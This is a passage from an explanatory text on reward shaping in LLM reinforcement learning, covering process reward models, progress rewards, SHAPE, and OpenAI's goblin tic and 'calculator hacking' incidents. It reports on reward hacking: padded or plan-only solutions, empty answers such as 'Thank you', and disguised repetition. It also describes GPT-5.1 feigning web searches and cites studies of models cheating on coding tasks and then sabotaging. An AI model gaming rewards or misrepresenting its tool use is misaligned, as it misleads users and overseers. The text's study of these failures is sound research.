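Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, clipping, replaces each score with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.9 or more earns 0, and a step that scores 0.3 loses 0.6. The twenty trivial steps then earn nothing. The model can still lose reward by writing a bad step, so the PRM continues to discourage mistakes. However, every additional step is now a risk with no possible gain, which favours short solutions.

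The second repair, differencing, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last earns only the reward for the answer. Suppose the first four steps of a five-step solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The total from the PRM cannot exceed 1, however many steps the model adds.

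This order of subtraction works because the learning algorithm credits a step with all the rewards from that point on. The second step earns 0.5 for being followed by a bad one, but the rewards from there on add up to 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is its own score. The third step likewise gets 0.3. Each step therefore receives credit for its own quality and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps.

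The table shows accuracy on MATH. In the first column, the model always chose its most probable next token, and in the second it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most probable tokens (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Final answer | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Final answer and summed scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Final answer and clipped scores | 30.3 | 28.4 |
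| Final answer and differenced scores | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Final answer, clipped and differenced scores | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Training with summed scores cut the model's accuracy in the first column to less than half its original level. That figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell severely in the later ones.

The repairs prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy only slightly over training on final answers alone. Gao and colleagues tested the two repairs combined on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models sampled each token, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with final-answer training. When they always chose the most probable token, accuracy was less than a point higher for five models and slightly lower for the sixth.

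They also tested two obvious remedies on solutions they had padded with repeated or meaningless text. One divides the total score by the number of steps, and the other subtracts a penalty for length. Both could still rank repetition above a correct solution. The average, for example, rises if the model repeats a closing line that scores higher than its other steps.

### Counting only the worst step

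Cheng and colleagues argue that the sum is the main cause of the problem. When researchers use a PRM to choose among solutions, they commonly rate each solution by its lowest step score, because one false step can ruin a proof. Training, by contrast, usually adds the scores. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise the expected value of

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

If w is the worst step, every step up to and including w receives the score of w as its return, because the earlier steps led to w. Steps after w receive 0 because they cannot change the minimum.

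The method needs no new learning algorithm. The program multiplies each score by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step, so the usual sum of future rewards is close to the minimum score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1.

Their PRM can give wrong steps negative scores. The table shows the credit each step of a four-step solution would receive before the algorithm compares that solution with other solutions to the same problem.

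| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the wrong step positive credit because a good step follows it, while taking their minimum penalizes the wrong step. The minimum also removes the incentive to pad a solution with extra steps, since twenty steps at 0.9 have the same minimum as five.

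Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When the scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five sets of mathematics problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The model had learned to plan without solving anything. Given a trigonometry problem, it listed seven stages, such as using an identity and combining the results, but never put in a number. Plans score well, probably because they contain little that can be wrong.

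The minimum kept training stable for much longer. The table shows average accuracy on the five sets. In the last row, the model could also earn a reward for the correct final answer, but only on a tenth of the problems.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answer | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum step score | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
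| Minimum step score, some final answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone was about as good as checking every final answer, and training with it took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the sets. The combination did best, but its 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on a score of 82.5% on a set of only 40 problems, where the other two rewards led to 60%. Without that set, the combination's lead over checking final answers alone shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. For the other two models, the lead is about 3 points with or without it. All the figures come from the best version saved during each run, which inflates every method's results.

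### The hacks that remained

Training on the minimum alone still ended in reward hacking. At around step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you" is not a mathematical error, and its score could not take into account that the solution would end there. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only the PRM. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

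Another hack came from the way the algorithm compared solutions. An early version subtracted an average step reward at every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two solutions both have a minimum of 0.8. The first step of a four-step solution gets 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, while a one-step solution gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The program split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped leaving them and wrote its whole solution as one step. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites several studies in which models padded their solutions or cut them to very few steps without becoming more accurate.

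Checking final answers did not prevent every collapse either. In one run with doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These earned full reward, and within five updates the model's accuracy collapsed. When Cheng and colleagues used a program to detect repeated text and gave such solutions no reward, the model began repeating itself in slightly different words.

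### Rewarding a rise in the chance of success

A PRM of this kind asks whether a step is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose measuring how much the step changes the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. If Φ(s) is that probability given the text so far, the reward for a step is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A trivial true statement barely changes the probability of reaching a correct answer, so even twenty of them earn almost no reward. But a wrong step can earn a positive reward if it suggests a useful idea.

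Rewarding the change in probability differs from rewarding a high probability. Suppose one step lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.50, and a step in a different solution raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. If the reward is the probability after the step, the first step gets the higher reward even though it did harm, because it started from a higher probability. If the reward is the change, the first step gets −0.05 and the second gets 0.20.

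The formula is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and the probability of success as the potential Φ. At the end of a solution, Φ equals C, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The changes in Φ from any state s to the end therefore add up to C − Φ(s). This is a second copy of the reward for the answer minus an amount already fixed at s, so the best policy stays the same.

For the same reason, the sum on its own gives the model little new guidance. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with the outcome plus α times that step's own change, leaving out the changes from later steps. This gives stronger guidance about individual steps but loses the guarantee of policy invariance.

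The probability of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. If the prover is the model in training, the process reward leads to the same updates as rewarding only the final answer, because the learning algorithm already estimates this probability. A weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

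One way to get a better prover is to let the model attempt the rest of the solution K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the prover's success probability after a good step, where p is 0.15, and after a bad step, where p is 0.05.

| Attempts, K | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
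|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Setlur and colleagues likewise found that the best K was above 1 but not very large, and that a prover weaker than the model in training could help that model improve. But if a step begins an unusual method that the prover cannot finish, the step loses reward even if the model in training could have finished it.

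They trained a network to predict the prover's progress, because running the prover after every step would be slow. They tested the approach on Google's Gemma 2 models and compared it with a learned model that scores only complete solutions. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples and reached more than 6% higher accuracy. Earlier automatically trained PRMs had improved on such outcome models by only 1 to 2%.

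### SHAPE: progress with a charge for length

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses no learned reward model. It divides each solution into 8 or 16 segments, cutting where the model was most uncertain about its next token. At each cut, the model makes eight attempts to answer immediately, each in at most 16 tokens. The potential Φ is the share of these answers that are correct. The model can raise Φ only by answering correctly more often, which leaves little room for exploitation. However, useful groundwork earns nothing if the model still cannot guess the answer afterwards.

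The credit for segment k is

A_k = C + α[γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)]

with α = 0.3. The unusual part is γ_k, which depends on the length of the segment, L_k:

γ_k = max(0.9, 1 − 0.1 · L_k / L_ref)

where L_ref is a reference length that the designers choose. A very short segment has a discount factor near 1, and one that reaches the reference length has 0.9.

Suppose a segment raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75. If the segment is very short, the term in brackets is about 0.25. If it is the reference length, the term is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. A segment of that length that makes no progress loses 0.075 if the potential is 0.75, and nothing if the potential is 0. The model can explore freely while it is far from the answer, but is penalized for rambling once it is close. Ai and colleagues call this penalty a "reasoning tax".

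The length penalty is designed to break policy invariance so that the model prefers short solutions. An ordinary potential could not do this. For example, using Zhang and colleagues' predictions of the remaining length as a potential would not make the best policy's solutions any shorter unless the base reward already penalized length.

Ai and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that correct solutions always earn more than incorrect ones if α is below 0.5. With α = 0.3, each segment of a correct solution receives at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each segment of an incorrect one receives at most 0.3. The model therefore cannot gain by giving a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one.

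The minimum discount factor also affects whether an improvement is rewarded. A rise in potential from 7/8 to 1 earns 0.9 − 0.875 = 0.025 with a factor of 0.9, but loses 0.175 with a factor of 0.7. When Ai and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.7, solutions became about a quarter shorter and performance collapsed, because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the discounting penalty. Even a factor of 0.9 would penalize a rise from 15/16 to 1, which is possible with sixteen trial answers instead of eight. Müller and Kudenko also found shaping rewards with the wrong sign in grids where each step made little progress.

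The next table shows average accuracy and solution length on five sets of mathematics problems. GRPO rewards only the final answer. MRT, an earlier method by Qu and colleagues, also uses trial answers but does not penalize length.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
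| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE raised accuracy by about 3 points and shortened solutions by 23 to 32%. The accuracy figures are more reliable than many in this area because they are based on about 1,000 solutions for each set of problems. The gains also carried over to programming problems that were not part of the training. Dividing solutions into eight segments added 17% overhead to training.

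MRT had already achieved 60 to 76% of the reduction in length, so the tax can explain only part of it. The main comparison also omits GRPO with an ordinary length penalty, which would have shown whether the potential was needed for the remaining reduction.

Ai and colleagues argue that MRT has a loophole. It credits a segment with C + α[C − Φ(s_k)], so a success from a hopeless position earns more than one from a promising position. They suspect that the model learned to get into trouble on purpose and then recover, and point out that segments that lowered the potential became more common late in MRT's training. The formula gives little support for this explanation. Φ(s_k) is fixed before segment k begins, and the segment that lowered it gets no credit for the later recovery. C − Φ(s_k) is also the sum of the changes in potential from that point on, which is the safe form of shaping. Unstable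 training could have produced the same pattern.

### When step rewards are worth having

The best-known project to reject PRMs is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers trained a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists their reasons for abandoning PRMs after early attempts: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to judge as correct or incorrect, and a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, which fits the late collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw.

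SHAPE avoids most of these objections. It splits solutions wherever the model is uncertain and scores each segment by the answers that follow, so nobody has to define a step or decide whether a segment is correct. It also has no reward model to exploit or retrain. But it works only when a program can check the final answer, and DeepSeek's simple rules also work in that case.

The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that process reward models are unnecessary when answers can be checked. The evidence mostly supports this for mathematics problems that a model already solves some of the time. Models learn well from rewards for final answers, and step rewards add a few points of accuracy, speed up training or shorten solutions.

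Rewarding final answers is much less useful when the model almost never succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. In all other groups, every attempt gets the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. A PRM, or rewards for resembling an expert's steps or trying unusual answers, can provide that signal by scoring failed attempts differently.

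*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a PRM in this way on a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The correct answer always earns 1, however the PRM scores the reasoning. An answer of 118, which results from one particular oversight at the end, earns 0.6, and any other answer earns partial credit from the PRM. Models often repeat early steps to collect more of this credit, so the PRM also deducts 0.3 when it detects a loop in a solution without the correct answer. Dense rewards can need this much protection. The designers had to anticipate the likely mistake, and a model might still disguise its repetitions, as the one trained by Cheng and colleagues did.

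Intermediate rewards may also help with long tasks in which a model acts in an environment, because success may depend on dozens of actions. Zhao and colleagues' *World Potential Model* did better on such tasks than rewards for the final outcome alone. This result supports using intermediate rewards but doesn't show that they are necessary, since models trained only on outcomes also learned.

Creative writing and many everyday requests have no final answer to check, and the handbook suggests that rewarding the outcome alone may be insufficient for them. DeepSeek also used learned rewards for such tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since extended to cover DeepSeek-R1), it trained DeepSeek-R1 on a learned model of human preferences only in the last stage, after rule-based rewards had established the model's reasoning. This limited the time the model had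 to learn to exploit the preference model, but *DeepSeek-R1* still describes reliable rewards for such tasks as an unsolved problem.

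## Rewards for style and tool use in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

A program can't check a chatbot's style against a correct answer, so developers train the chatbot with rewards for features they recognise as good style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such reward led the GPT-5 models, the language models behind ChatGPT, to mention goblins far too often. In a separate incident, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, and both habits reached the public.

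### The goblins

Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option was "Nerdy". Selecting it added a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. The prompt described a playful and wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world and undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI also used a reward designed to encourage this personality during reinforcement learning.

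OpenAI first saw the problem in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked OpenAI to include them in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

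Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with the personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of this. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

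OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses the model had produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This figure is a share of datasets and does not measure the size of the preference. The Deep Feed (2026) reported that the reward model scored creature words "76.2% more favorably", which is a claim about size. The figure would be 76.2% whether creature words earned an extra 0.01 or an extra 0.5 in 16 of 21 datasets. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would still score higher in about half the datasets by chance.

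The size of the extra reward matters because training can amplify a preference. In the formula that Luo and colleagues used for the robot arm and its drawers, an extra reward of Δ multiplies the odds of a response by exp(Δ/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behavior. OpenAI's post doesn't give Δ or β, but suppose 1% of responses mention goblins and β is 0.05. An extra reward of 0.01 then raises the share to about 1.2%, while an extra reward of 0.1 raises it to about 6.9%.

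The audit also doesn't show that the word itself earned the extra reward. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured their general tone. OpenAI could test this by replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the response, but the post reports no such test. Either way, training would encourage the goblins along with the rest of a high-scoring response.

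### Goblins without the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins were in responses without it. OpenAI tracked the word "goblin" during training, with and without the prompt, and found that its frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. For example, if goblins went from 1 in 100 responses to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they might go from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

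A language model uses the same network for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others too, unless some other reward discourages it there. An agent that kept a separate table of estimates for each personality would not have this problem, because a reward for one personality would leave the other tables unchanged.

OpenAI describes a second route through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses word for word. Some of these examples come from the model's own output during reinforcement learning. If that output contains a rewarded tic, so will the examples, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce it. Suppose the model's own responses make up a fifth of the examples, and 5% of them mention goblins. Then 1% of all the examples mention goblins, and a model that learns to imitate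 them will mention goblins in about 1% of its responses, even if training no longer rewards the word.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This fits the explanation about fine-tuning data but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so OpenAI may also have trained it on the faulty reward. In its post, OpenAI does not estimate how much the fine-tuning data and the reward each contributed.

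To fix this, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward alone would probably not have been enough. Randløv and Alstrøm could change their reward and train a new bicycle agent from scratch, but developers who train each model partly on text from earlier models also have to clean that text.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the network, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want to restore the habit. The post gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes.

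Experiments on whether more serious reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a case where it did not lead to the worst kinds of misbehaviour, but cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then engaged in sabotage and other misconduct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that an OpenAI model increasingly followed what it believed its grader preferred as reinforcement learning went on. None of this research studied shaping terms.

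### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched for information. For example, if a user asked when a museum opens, the model might use the tool to add 1 and 1, then answer from memory as if it had checked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) called this "calculator hacking".

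OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured across the GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception in 7.7% of sampled real traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and 1.6% for its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures combine several kinds of deception, such as inventing facts and misreporting what a tool returned, so they don't show how common calculator hacking was.

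Neither the paper nor its announcement explains which reward encouraged the behaviour. One plausible cause is a reward for using the browser, since well-researched answers usually involve a search. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the model is right 95% of the time from memory. A real search raises this to 97%, but the longer response reduces the reward by 0.04. To encourage searching, the designers add 0.05 for using the browser.

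| Behaviour | Expected reward without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Search, then answer | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Do a trivial sum in the browser, then answer from memory | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The bonus makes searching more rewarding than answering from memory, as the designers intended, but it makes the trivial sum more rewarding still. The bonus for touching the football similarly favoured touches over goals.

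OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a different incentive. An answer based on a search normally has to cite its sources, and training may penalise bad citations, whereas a calculation needs no citation. Both incentives could have been present.

### Looking for it before release

Many pre-release tests use prompts chosen to provoke known failures. Williams and colleagues look for unknown failures by simulating a model's deployment. They take recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another language model counts how often each kind occurs. After the release, the researchers repeat the count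 on real conversations with the new model to check their estimates.

The simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.1 in retrospect and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI describes the result as limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. The audit could easily miss a rarer one, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

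The audit looked for misaligned behaviour, which would hardly include mentioning a goblin in a metaphor. The same simulated responses could also show changes in style if a program counted every word in them and flagged those that had become much more common than in the previous model's responses. Someone would still have to decide which increases mattered, since many words become more common for ordinary reasons.

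### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Williams and colleagues also used the simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across the GPT-5 models they studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking.

| Model and measurement | Cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, observed | 11.0 |
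| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, observed | 35.2 |

In 700,000 responses, that is the difference between about 12 cases and about 246. The forecast also predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2 instead of 21.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate its responses from real conversations in the simulation. The rates in the regenerated responses did not match those in the originals, which suggests that the main problem was the simulated environment and not a change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues suspect that their software for generating responses differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses a tool.

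The researchers finalised this forecast, using an improved simulation, after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the results from real conversations. An earlier version of the simulation had informed the GPT-5.4 system card, in which OpenAI judged very significant increases in misbehaviour unlikely. Calculator hacking tripled but still occurred in only about one response in 2,800, so whether the increase contradicts that judgement depends on what counts as very significant. The paper does not explain why the behaviour became more common again.

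### How far these rewards were shaping

OpenAI wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful for its own sake, so the reward for playfulness may have been part of the base reward rather than a shaping term. In that case the base reward was wrong, as it was for the rubbish-collecting robot, and converting the playfulness reward into a potential-based shaping term would only have removed the incentive for playfulness.

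If the main reward measured helpfulness and the Nerdy reward added a smaller amount for tone, the Nerdy reward worked much like a known-attribute term. But it was meant to change the model's final behaviour, whereas a shaping term is only supposed to help the agent learn that behaviour.

A reward for using the browser would be closer to ordinary shaping, because searching is a means to a well-supported answer. If the base reward could reliably distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones, OpenAI could remove the browser reward without changing the goal. Otherwise, the browser reward would be a proxy for part of the goal, like the points in the boat race.

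OpenAI has not published the reward functions, so outsiders cannot tell which description fits, how much weight the Nerdy reward had, or whether a response with three goblins scored higher than a response with one. They also cannot check the reward functions on paper the way Knox and colleagues checked those for self-driving cars.
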